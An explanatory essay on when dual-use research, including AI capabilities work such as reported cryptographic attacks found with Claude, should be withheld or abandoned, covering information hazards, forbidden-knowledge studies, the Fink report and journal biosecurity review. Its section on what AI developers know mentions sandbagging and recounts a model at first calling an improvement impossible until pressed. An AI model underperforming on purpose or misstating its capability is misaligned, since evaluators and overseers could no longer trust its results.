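# When AI capabilities research should be withheld or given up, and who decides

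## What is the difference between withholding research and giving it up?

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), posted on July 28, gave full details of a new attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, including code that demonstrates it. On December 5, the rival AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods.

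In both cases the companies had already done the research, and the remaining question was how much of it other people should see. Withholding means keeping all or part of a finished result from the public. Relinquishment means choosing not to do a line of research, or stopping it partway. Both leave the public without the knowledge, but a withheld result still exists, so its owners can act on it, warn others, or publish it later, and someone can steal it. Relinquishment leaves no result to use or leak unless the people who gave up the work resume it or someone else does it.

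The choice comes up mostly over dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give healthcare and energy as examples of beneficial ends, and biological and chemical weapons as examples of harmful ones. *Piloting of the global guidance framework*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), covers innovations that people misuse and also those that do harm inadvertently.

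*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. False information also does plenty of harm, but the remedy is to correct it. An information hazard is dangerous because the information is accurate, so a correct blueprint for a weapon is more worrying than a faulty one.

### From full publication to not doing the work

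Full publication is the default in science. The sociologist Robert Merton set out the ideal in 1942. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) takes four norms from Merton, two of which bear directly on openness: researchers share their findings, and other researchers look for flaws in them. Bostrom observes that hardly anyone argues for ignorance in general, though people accept withholding information in many particular cases, such as to keep juries impartial or patients anonymous.

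The most practical reason for openness is that it lets others check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers keys. A second Anthropic result, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, has no such quick test, and two of the company's researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. Publication makes checking possible but doesn't ensure that it happens. In a pilot study, Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of keeping an AI system's aims compatible with human values) and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The study was small and had only one coder, but the result is still poor.

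Openness also lets researchers build on each other's results. Earlier work had proved that HAWK would be open to attack if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry; Anthropic's model searched the literature and then found one. This example shows a risk of openness too, since open papers supplied the starting point for an attack. Scientists have a reason to tell rivals what those rivals would like to know, because whoever publishes first gets the recognition. Finally, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, argues that outsiders need some view of the projects inside a laboratory to hold it accountable for their ethics and safety.

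Researchers who publish a result in full lose control over who uses it. People who would misuse it get it on the same day as everyone else, and nobody can take it back. In practice, researchers seldom publish that fully. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) says that they already choose which outputs to push towards which audiences, and that the default in AI is often less open than it could be. Some of this reticence is commercial. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that when AI researchers held results back at the time, the reason was usually intellectual property.

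Delay is the mildest deliberate restriction. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and the public at the end of July. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which those who can fix a weakness hear of it first. When the technology is already in use, a delay protects its users while someone prepares a fix. But in the meantime those users do not know they are exposed, and someone else may find the weakness and keep it secret. A delay also needs an end. In Navaie's version, researchers announce straight away that they are holding something back and why, and release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist. Without the announcement, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers plan to release the work.

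Researchers can publish a finding but withhold the details needed to reproduce it. A safety paper, for example, might report that an attack on a model works but leave out the prompts. This warns the public but leaves other researchers unable to test the claim themselves. How much protection it provides depends on who reads the paper. Bostrom gives the example of the atomic bomb, where a well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using a fission reaction. Even a vague warning can create an attention hazard by pointing people towards a dangerous possibility they might have overlooked.

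Under managed access, vetted people see the sensitive material on agreed conditions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested this for AI, with effective information security as one condition of access. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the general lessons of risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the amount of detail shared to depend on security clearance or legal mandate. Managed access still allows some checking of the research, and it gives the material to people who can build defences.

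Sharing research only with selected people disadvantages everyone else and gives power to whoever selects them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that people with a stake in a model could use "alternative release strategies" as a pretext for suppressing awkward findings about it. It also feared that obscurity would drive others to recreate the systems underground, without proper controls.

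Another option is to tell only a government, which can order its own agencies to change their systems and may hold intelligence about adversaries that no company has. But people in other countries may depend on the same technology without being told of the weakness, and a government with its own spies can use a weakness that stays unrepaired. The December decision came close to this option. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and withheld their methods, but they also told the public that the weaknesses exist and urged a faster move to newer standards.

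Complete secrecy hides even the existence of the result, which avoids tipping off an adversary and lets the finder keep any advantage. It also prevents outsiders from checking the result, repairing the weakness or objecting to what the finder does with it. Secrecy is hard to maintain, because a clumsy attempt draws attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom describes as rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

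Giving up research means not doing it at all. This guards against dangers in the research itself, such as a laboratory accident, which keeping the results secret cannot do. It also leaves no results to leak. Bostrom argues that a country far ahead in military technology can lose by inventing the next weapon early, because if secrecy can keep it only about one generation ahead of its rivals, faster invention gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner. But giving up research also means losing every benefit it would have brought, including defensive ones, and it achieves little if someone else does the work.

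The choice between withholding research and giving it up depends largely on whether the danger exists before the research does. The December weaknesses were in the mathematics all along, as Anthropic and OpenAI stress, so leaving them unfound would not have removed them. By contrast, a new strain of virus or a newly trained model poses no danger until someone makes it.

### What AI developers know

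In AI the dispute centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and on three bodies of knowledge about them.

One kind of information a developer can withhold is what a frontier model can do and how the developer built it. This includes the model's scores on tests of, say, mathematics or programming, and the training data, computing power and methods behind those scores. Developers put some of this in a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, training data, performance and safety features.

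Elicitation methods are ways of drawing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training, and they can greatly change its measured performance. When an Anthropic researcher first set Claude to work on AES, the model did not engage with the problem, and its output described improvement as impossible. The researcher replied that models tend to assume this and need a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote the software that organised its own work, and after about a week it had an attack on a weakened version of AES that was at least 200 times faster than the previous best. A published score therefore records a model's performance under one set of conditions, and the model may be capable of considerably more. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some of the research on assessing dangerous capabilities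 as an area of mutual interest, but cautions that methods for eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists subjects for these evaluations, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception and unconstrained autonomy. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

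Evaluation results are often less definite than a score suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A reassuring result may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to elicit it, or that the model performed below its capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The Singapore document of 2025 described the science of such evaluations as nascent, and the 2026 edition still describes it as "not fully mature".

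### Publishing a finding and releasing a model

A developer decides separately whether to publish what it knows about a model and whether to let people use the model. Someone who reads a paper still needs the skill and equipment to apply it, whereas a model can do part of the work for its user. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. A company can manage access to a model in this way and still publish all its research findings. It can also publish an attack without releasing the model that found it.

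A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the service off. It gives up most of that control if it releases an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can remove such a model's safeguards much more easily, and that nobody can recall all the copies. In this respect an open-weight release resembles full publication. It also has some of the same benefits, since outside researchers can study the model, look for flaws, and adapt it to languages with few resources.

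Keeping a model closed may only delay others from gaining its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent tests. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could eliminate that lead at once, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

### Who could make the choice

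Different parties can intervene at different stages of research. A researcher picks the question and decides whether to write up the answer. The researcher's employer, usually a company or university, controls the laboratory or computers and often has a say over publication. A funder can cause research to be given up by refusing to pay for it before it begins. A journal usually sees a finished manuscript, so it can affect only how much of the work is published. Governments can classify results, attach conditions to grants or forbid work within their borders. International bodies mostly issue guidance or host negotiations where states agree to binding treaties.

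WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) lists all of these among the parties who share responsibility in the life sciences, along with educators, standard-setting institutions and civil society. Even in biology, where the argument is much older than in AI, WHO finds no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research. Many journal editors and publishers weigh them voluntarily, and their practices vary.

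## Is any knowledge too dangerous to seek?

Stories about knowledge that people should have left alone go back at least to Pandora's box and the Garden of Eden. The literary critic Roger Shattuck examined them in *Forbidden Knowledge* (1996). According to The American Conservative's *What Can I Know?*, Shattuck found that the idea of forbidden knowledge was constant in Western culture until the Romantic era, when it came under attack.

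Shattuck sorted forbidden knowledge into six categories. The first is knowledge beyond human reach, and the second is knowledge that a religious, moral or secular authority prohibits. The third is dangerous, destructive or unwelcome knowledge, and the fourth is fragile or delicate knowledge, such as the details of a private life. The fifth is "double-bound" knowledge, in which sympathy interferes with judgement, so that a juror who fully adopts a murderer's point of view may stop seeing the murder as a crime. The sixth is ambiguous knowledge.

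Hazardous science belongs mainly to the category of dangerous, destructive or unwelcome knowledge. That category is too broad, because it groups a method for making a deadly virus with a truth that people would rather not hear. A government may also prohibit hazardous science, but a ban doesn't show whether it was right to impose one.

In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) found that older writing on the subject described two main types of forbidden knowledge. The first is knowledge that people can get only by unacceptable means, and the second is knowledge that gives humans powers thought to belong to God. For the second type they cite, among others, the philosopher Carl Cohen's 1977 article "When May Research Be Stopped?". An appeal to God's powers can settle a dispute only among people who agree on what those powers are. Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of science,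 argued that scientists, unlike Adam and Eve, have no all-knowing authority to tell them what is off limits. People have to set limits with partial knowledge. Johnson concluded that arguments about forbidding research distract from the more important question of who chooses the directions of science, and how.

That may be right about science policy in general, but a researcher with a worrying experiment still has to decide what to do with it. It helps to know whether the method is wrong, the finding is offensive, or someone may put the result to dangerous use. People often confuse these objections. Kiwan (2024), in *‘Forbidden’ Knowledge*, interviewed academics about research that should not go ahead and grouped their worries under misuse, uncomfortable truths and taboo. The paper lists a law professor's concern about research on children and foetuses under taboo, though the concern is at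 least partly about method.

### When the method is wrong

Almost everyone accepts that some experiments should not be done. In *Unacceptable Images*, Kitcher describes what he calls the "scientific faithful", who want inquiry free of moral, political and religious interference. Even they agree that nobody should repeat the Nazi doctors' experiments or the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. They also wouldn't let anyone breed children in controlled environments to separate nature from nurture, however much it would teach.

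The objection holds whatever the experiment finds, but a different method can sometimes remove it. It also applies to some hazardous research. People who live near a laboratory have not agreed to the risk of an accident there, so a dangerous experiment can wrong them even if its findings are harmless. The remedy is to make the work safer or give it up.

A case for stopping research needs some estimate of how likely the harm is and what would be lost by giving up the work. In the 1970s, some opponents of recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, wanted a total ban because even supposedly low-risk experiments carried some possibility of catastrophe. But nobody can rule out catastrophe from any really new technique, or from the decision to do without it, since the technique might have stopped an epidemic.

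### When the finding offends

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, has also argued that some questions are better left alone because of what the answers would do to people. He starts from John Stuart Mill's defence of free expression. Eigi explains in *Two Millian Arguments* that Kitcher takes the main aim of Mill's defence to be the freedom to pursue one's own version of the good life. If a society already treats a group as inferior, research into whether the group's members are naturally less able can threaten that freedom for the people who have least of it.

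Kitcher adds that people need far less evidence to keep a stereotype than to give one up, so a weak study supporting the stereotype can do damage that stronger studies against it will not undo. According to *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement*, Kitcher holds that researchers in such conditions must refrain from these studies, whatever results they expect.

A duty to refrain from research does not by itself justify banning it. In *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, Mercer lists three conclusions that Kitcher stated, of which he endorsed only the first: researchers should stop such work, universities should discourage it, and governments should forbid it. In a passage quoted in *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research* (Silk, 2019), Kitcher explains that a ban would suggest that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth and would let its opponents pose as "the gallant heirs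 of Galileo".

Silk also describes a less drastic proposal by the philosopher Janet Kourany. Under it, a scientist comparing rates of domestic violence in black and white communities would first look for causes such as poverty and racism, and could consider race as an explanation only if those explanations failed. This changes the order of the research and leaves the question open, but someone must still decide when the first explanations have failed.

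All such proposals face the difficulty that offensive findings are sometimes true and important. A rule against offensive findings would have applied to Darwin, Kitcher's own example, who told a friend that disclosing his theory was "like confessing a murder". It would also have applied to Descartes, whom Kempner and colleagues mention. After hearing of Galileo's punishment, he kept back two works, which appeared only after his death.

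Kitcher's argument also depends on predicting how a study will affect people's lives, but he doubts such predictions elsewhere. Carnegie Council's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2002), a review of Kitcher's book of that name, quotes his remark that "we know remarkably little" about how inquiry affects the quality of our lives. Eigi looks for a remedy in a different reading of Mill, by the philosopher Helen Longino, whose work stresses criticism from many points of view. If the problem is a field's bias towards conclusions that hurt the underprivileged, bringing in more critics addresses that bias, while leaving the field to those who ignore the duty to refrain may make it worse.

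### When the use is dangerous

Kitcher imagines research showing that broccoli, bananas and bluefish, cooked in the right combination, would explode with more force than the bombs dropped on Japan, so that anyone with a kitchen could destroy a city. He thinks even the scientific faithful may admit that the researcher ought to stop. They would add that the case is extreme, because for nearly all research nobody can calculate the harms and benefits in advance.

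They are right that the exploding dinner is an extreme example, since it has no good use and needs no skill, whereas most dual-use research has real benefits and takes some expertise to misuse. But "nearly all research is unpredictable" is a poor defense of a project whose dangerous use is plain from the start. In 2000 the technologist Bill Joy went much further and called for people to give up whole fields of technology, which needs a far stronger argument than this one example.

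A finding that could be put to dangerous use calls for a different response from one that is offensive. A false claim about a group can hurt its members as badly as a true one, and open criticism is the best way to show that it is false. But openly criticising an accurate weapon recipe spreads it and may improve it. The usual defence of controversial science is that other scientists will correct its errors, which offers no protection when a hazardous result is accurate.

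Kitcher's reason for opposing bans is also weaker for weapon recipes. A ban on studying race and intelligence may strengthen prejudice by making people suspect that the truth is being hidden. Forbidding a weapon recipe, however, doesn't give anyone the recipe. At worst, it creates an attention hazard by drawing people's attention to a dangerous idea.

### What scientists leave alone

Scientists already give up a good deal of research without any ban. Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz published early results in *Science* in 2005, and the 2011 paper gives the full account. They drew names at random from faculty lists at the ten top-ranked US universities in each discipline, and found drug and alcohol researchers through a federal grants database. They approached 95 people, reached 76 and interviewed 41 in 2002 and 2003, mostly by telephone. The interviewees were ten sociologists, nine microbiologists,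 nine drug and alcohol researchers, six neuroscientists, six industrial psychologists and only one computer scientist.

CBS News' *Scientific Method* reported that half of the researchers interviewed for the 2005 paper felt constrained by formal limits, and even more felt the effect of informal or unspoken rules. In the 2011 account, the constraint that interviewees mentioned most was the mere expectation of trouble, which they had learned from stories about colleagues. One drug and alcohol researcher knew people who had lost funding for studying whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, and some of them had left the field.

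One researcher avoided a treatment that rewards cocaine users with vouchers for staying clean, believing it worked very well but imagining the story on the front page of the local paper. A student who wanted to study sexual harassment at work changed her thesis because she could not find companies willing to ask their employees about it. A microbiologist avoided working with primates for fear of violent animal rights activists. Several interviewees would not study genetics and intelligence. In all, 39 percent said that they or their colleagues had dropped or not published work because some part of it contradicted their discipline's accepted beliefs.

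Hardly any of these cases involve a result that someone could use as a weapon. Most concern offence, access or personal safety, so the study is better evidence about controversial science than about hazardous science. The survey questions at the end of each interview have the same gap, since none of them covered whether a journal should reject a sound, ethical paper that would help someone kill people. Of the 41 researchers, 36 agreed that a journal should reject a paper whose data came from unethical methods, and 37 disagreed that it should reject one whose results clash with society's norms.

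The study's design limits what we can conclude from its numbers. The researchers chose successful academics at leading universities and told them that the subject was forbidden knowledge, so people with relevant experiences may have been more willing to take part. Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?* repeats the 2005 finding that about 42 percent had seen their work become a target of public censure. With 41 participants, that figure could be off by about 15 percentage points either way even if the sample were random. Kempner and colleagues say the sample is too small to compare disciplines. It included one computer scientist, which is too few to represent a field they chose partly because encryption matters to national security.

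Interviews also cannot reveal questions that never occurred to anyone, how much knowledge society lost, or whether it was better off without some of it. They provide good evidence of how the pressure works, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

Some of the pressure did good. One neuroscientist said that arguing with animal rights activists had made researchers more careful about which animals they used. Johnson told CBS News that a profession needs norms and some self-regulation, as long as its members do not live in fear over work they think is legitimate. In a later survey about contested conclusions, reported in The Psychologist, professors ranged from not at all reluctant to extremely reluctant to share their views, and most thought that nobody should discourage the research.

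### Laws and unwritten rules

A law is public, unlike a colleague's disapproval. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* pointed out that formal rules, however restrictive, are at least transparent and open to political change. But laws against whole kinds of research have a discouraging history.

Legislators find it hard to define what they want to ban. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, bills in five US states defined human cloning in words that seemed to outlaw identical twins but not the technique that had produced Dolly. Legislators are also slow to revise laws. A 1958 US rule banned every food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals might cause cancer at very high doses, yet Congress did not change the rule until 1996. That rule is only an analogy because it governed products, but a ban on research in a fast-moving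 field would probably become outdated faster.

Research can also move abroad. Some embryonic stem cell scientists left for countries with more permissive rules, and Silk warns that research driven abroad may face looser ethical standards. An international ban would prevent this if countries could agree on one. Every country that took a position at the United Nations wanted to ban cloning for reproduction, but the effort faltered because they disagreed about cloning for medicine.

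Politicians can also block research. One of Kempner's interviewees recalled a congressman holding up a budget of billions of dollars until the National Institutes of Health dropped a study of marijuana and sexual behaviour. A ban can also prevent benefits that nobody foresaw. In the 1960s, few people would have guessed that research on bacterial enzymes would give biologists their basic tools for cutting and joining DNA.

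These are good reasons to keep bans narrow, but they do not show that every ban fails, since the examples are all failures and nobody has compared them with successes. A small laboratory is much easier to move than a project that depends on a rare material or an enormous machine. A ban that only slows the work may also be enough if its purpose was to gain time for a defence.

The usual alternative is to rely on codes of conduct, professional reputation and limits on publication. These are easier to amend than laws, and a bad reputation follows a scientist across borders. But researchers interviewed by Kempner described how reputation and peer pressure stopped research on treatments they considered ethical and effective. An unwritten rule can be as badly drawn as the cloning bills, and no legislature can repeal it. A written code that its drafters have to defend in public avoids some of the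 faults of both laws and unwritten rules.

### Does a right to inquire include a right to publish?

Many scientists claim a right to free inquiry. One sociologist told Kempner's team, "I'm a First Amendment absolutist", referring to the part of the US Constitution that protects speech. The amendment protects what people say much more strongly than when and where they say it, and it is uncertain whether it also protects experiments. Two-thirds of the 41 interviewees agreed that scientists must seek and report the truth regardless of its implications. More than half agreed that society may limit what scientists study and how, so some must have agreed with both.

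The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Kiwan interviewed, would restrict publication more readily than research. Singer once objected to "The H-Bomb Secret", a magazine article describing how to make a hydrogen bomb, but not to the research behind it. US law tends the other way, protecting publication more firmly than research. Both positions treat research and publication separately, and a right to one does not automatically imply a right to the other.

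The best argument for tying the search for knowledge to its publication is that other people need to check the work. But work can be checked without being made public, and in some cases managed access would provide the critics. The argument is also stronger for a theory about human nature than for a set of instructions, because people ought to be able to answer a theory that describes them.

Unpredictability, too, is a better defence of doing research than of publishing it. Nobody knows at the start of a project what it will find, but the researchers know the result by the time the paper is ready, though they may still misjudge its uses. In 2003, after an outcry over a paper in *Science* on making poliovirus from scratch, a group of editors of leading journals stated that an editor may sometimes conclude that the potential harm of publishing outweighs the benefits. The later dispute over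 the H5N1 bird flu papers was a much harder test of that principle.

Singer also saw that separating the two can fail, because someone may find out about a result that its owners meant to keep secret. For something like an engineered pandemic virus, Singer thought it might be better not to do the research at all, though such cases would be "pretty rare".

### Do researchers answer for what others do?

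Several of Kempner's interviewees distinguished between producing knowledge and using it. A microbiologist said that knowledge is one thing and "what you do with it is something else". On this view, the person who misuses a discovery is to blame, not the scientist who made it.

Researchers can also be responsible for harm that others do with their work, although a murderer cannot shift the guilt onto a chemist. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground has done wrong, even if another person pulls the trigger. Writing about biology in 2007, the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid held that the possible actions of others are what give a well-meaning researcher a dilemma. The researcher wants to promote health but can see that the same work might help someone to kill. There would be no dilemma if other people's choices removed all of the researcher's responsibility.

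Scientists can reply that other people in society are responsible for managing how science is used. Kitcher calls this view "Science proposes, society disposes", and tests it on the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA. Everyone could see that genetic tests might lead to people losing jobs or insurance, and solutions were not hard to find in principle, but Kitcher wrote more than a decade after the project began that virtually nothing had been done. According to Carnegie Council, the project had set money aside to study its ethical and social effects, but the National Institutes of Health refused funds to the working group considering them, and its chair resigned. Congress eventually restricted genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers in 2008, eighteen years after the project started. Scientists who rely on society to deal with a danger should therefore check whether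 anyone is doing so, and how long it will take.

A researcher's responsibility for harm depends on what they could have foreseen and how much their work contributed. Ian Wilmut, one of the scientists behind Dolly the sheep, wanted to copy farm animals with valuable genes, and it would be harsh to blame him for every later scheme to clone a human being. A researcher is much more responsible if they publish a complete method for causing harm when warning the people who could prevent it would have been enough. Publication makes less difference if someone else would probably have found the method soon, but that doesn't excuse the failure to warn.

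## What did the Fink report recommend for dangerous biology?

In early 2001, Australian scientists reported that a mouse virus they had altered could kill vaccinated mice. That summer the US National Academy of Sciences began to consider whether anyone was checking biology research for its possible use in weapons. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed made the question urgent, and in April 2002 the National Academies set up a committee under Gerald Fink, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (National Research Council, 2004), is usually called the Fink report.

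The committee found that existing rules protected laboratory workers and limited access to dangerous microbes. But no national or international body was responsible for weighing an experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began.

### Three papers already in print

The Australian team had been trying to make an infectious contraceptive for wild mice. They added a gene that affects the immune system to mousepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people. The altered virus killed 60 percent of infected mice, even in a naturally resistant strain, and also killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could do the same to smallpox, and said the *Journal of Virology* should have cut the methods or rejected the paper.

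The Fink committee thought the journal was right to publish. Other scientists had already described the techniques, so an attacker learned little from them, while defenders learned that an altered virus might overcome vaccination and could start looking for treatments. These reasons are in tension, because a paper with nothing new in it for specialists cannot warn them of much. The committee answered that the methods were familiar but the deaths of vaccinated mice were somewhat surprising. That is plausible, but it means the paper's most useful finding was also its most hazardous. Harris (2007), in *Dual Use Biotechnology Research*, adds that an American scientist later built on the work and made a mousepox virus that killed every infected mouse, even those given both a vaccine and antiviral drugs.

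In 2002, Eckard Wimmer's team in New York reported that it had built infectious poliovirus from made-to-order DNA. A congressman proposed a resolution criticising the publication, but it did not pass. The committee saw little danger in the publication, since scientists had long known that this was possible and the method was too laborious to help a terrorist. The second reason soon weakened. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007), the poliovirus took three years to make, and a year later another group built a virus of similar size in two weeks.

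Ariella Rosengard and colleagues compared a smallpox protein that disables part of the human immune system with its counterpart in the virus used in smallpox vaccine. The smallpox version was nearly a hundred times more active. Some readers might worry that the finding suggested a way to make the vaccine virus more harmful. According to a published commentary, such a virus was very unlikely to be nearly as harmful as smallpox, and the committee noted that researchers could now look for ways to block the protein.

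The committee did not object to any of the three publications, although it rated the risk of misuse higher for the mousepox and smallpox papers than for the poliovirus one. It concluded that only scientific experts could make such judgements, and only case by case.

### Seven experiments of concern

In its recommendations, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* names seven kinds of "experiments of concern". They are experiments that would:

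- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which hosts a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

An experiment on the list would need a review before it began or, if already done, before full publication. The committee did not want to ban these experiments. Scientists who study infectious disease routinely change a microbe's genes to learn what makes it dangerous, so a ban would also have stopped work on vaccines and treatments. The committee limited the list to microbes and to plausible near-term dangers, and expected others to extend it.

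### How the review would work

The process would start with the researchers. Most life scientists had never had to think about biological weapons, so the committee wanted professional societies to teach them. Researchers would state on their existing safety approval form whether their project belonged to any of the seven categories.

The form would go to the institution's biosafety committee, a local group that reviews work with recombinant DNA. About 400 of these committees had registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. The local committee would weigh the project's benefits against its dangers, then approve it, refuse it if current guidelines forbade it, or refer it to an expanded Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at NIH. The national committee could approve the work, ask for changes or recommend against it, and the NIH director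 might make the final decision.

A new advisory board of scientists and security experts would support the system but would not approve individual experiments. It would keep the list up to date and advise editors on particular manuscripts if they asked. Journals would make the last check, using their own procedures.

The Fink committee modeled its proposal on the NIH guidelines that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA. It credited those guidelines with preventing harm while the field grew. But the fears of the 1970s mostly turned out to be unfounded, and NIH later dropped most of the restrictions, so the guidelines never faced a severe test. They also dealt mainly with accidents. Reviewers need to understand the microbe to judge the risk of an accident, but to judge the risk of misuse they also need some idea of who might misuse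 it.

### Why the committee trusted scientists and journals

The committee opposed government regulation of publication. It doubted that any regulation could define dangerous research in advance. It also feared that a vague category of "sensitive but unclassified" findings would drive scientists away from biodefence, which it considered a greater risk than accidentally publishing something harmful. Since 1985, US policy had been to classify federally funded basic research where security required it and leave the rest unrestricted. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes this policy as allowing only open publication or classification, which makes it hard for officials to ask that a few details be left out.

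The committee acknowledged that full methods sections could also help terrorists and foreign weapons programmes. It measured neither risk, so its preference for self-governance rested on judgement. Its members also had a stake in how research was governed. Most came from universities, and Miller reported in *Scientists Brave New Bioterrorism World* that some said they had acted to head off stricter government rules.

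The committee was also sceptical of rules that applied only in the United States. The mousepox work was Australian, and the skills and materials for such research were available around the world. American restrictions alone would hold back American science and give little protection, so the committee proposed an international forum to develop common standards. Harris reports that about 60 percent of the nearly 14,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals in 2002 had authors from outside the United States. This is a good argument for international rules, but the committee's own review system was national, and the committee could only hope that other countries would copy it.

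### The editors' statement and the NSABB

Journal editors had acted before the committee finished. After the outcry over the poliovirus paper, the Journal Editors and Authors Group published its *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The 32 signatories included the editors of *Nature* and *Science*, several government officials, and Fink, Wimmer and Rosengard. They agreed that some information is too risky to publish but admitted that they could not define such information. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, which may be impossible once an editor has cut the hazardous parts.

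The Bush administration created the advisory board in March 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), though it did not meet until June 2005. Its remit covered only unclassified research that the US government conducts or supports.

In 2007 the NSABB proposed criteria for deciding which research needed attention. Almost any biology could be misused, so the board singled out "dual-use research of concern", which is research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materials. The definition leaves out results nobody could foresee and work several steps away from a weapon. The lead researcher would make the first assessment. If the research met the definition, the institution would review how likely misuse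 was, how bad it could be and how to reduce the risk.

Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, points out that the NSABB described who should do the weighing but not how. The proposal received no official response until the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers, and a government policy followed in March 2012. By 2017 federal policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment, and a 2026 policy has a list resembling the Fink committee's.

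### What journals found when they looked

Journals have flagged very few manuscripts. Rappert reports that the American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. The publisher of *Nature* identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason. As far as Rappert could tell, no formal civilian review since 2003 had found that the risks outweighed the benefits. In the bird flu case, the NSABB first advised leaving out details and then reversed itself.

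The microbiology society's journals have one of the more thorough systems for screening manuscripts for dual-use concerns. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic search for worrying terms and a set of questions for manual review. Flagged papers go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. The journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though they had published some with an accompanying editorial.

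Most journals do much less. *One Study, Two Paths* cites a survey of 400 life-science journals by Resnik and colleagues, which got 155 replies. Only 7.7 percent had a written dual-use policy, and 5.8 percent had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". Rejecting a paper may not achieve much, because researchers can submit it to another journal. Science Editor reported on a meeting where editors did not settle whether to warn one another about rejected papers, and almost all thought a single policy for every journal would be a problem.

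The numbers may be low because dangerous manuscripts are rare, or because the reviews are set up to find few of them. Rappert observes that reviewers take the benefits of research for granted but want evidence of the risks, which few of them have the knowledge to assess. They also review each paper separately, and because science is cumulative, somebody can nearly always show that earlier papers had already revealed most of the dangerous information. A long line of research could therefore reach a dangerous result without any single paper seeming to add much.

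Some scientists may also hold back before they submit anything to a journal. In a 2007 survey that Rappert cites, nearly one in six respondents had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. But only 16 percent of those invited completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. In 2013, researchers who had found a new type of botulinum toxin, which had no effective treatment, consulted federal agencies and then, with the journal's agreement, left its genetic sequence out of their papers until an antitoxin became available.

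Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for similar material in preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. A keyword search reduced 52,713 biology preprints to 2,361, and a language model then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent. It flagged 114 for dual-use research of concern. If those 1,000 were typical of the 2,361, that is about one in 200 of all the preprints, against one in several thousand manuscripts at the journals. The comparison is rough, because people didn't check the scores on a large scale and a flag doesn't mean that a paper would help anyone cause harm. But it suggests that the journals' figures depend heavily on how the journals look for such research. Once a preprint is online, a journal protects very little by refusing the paper.

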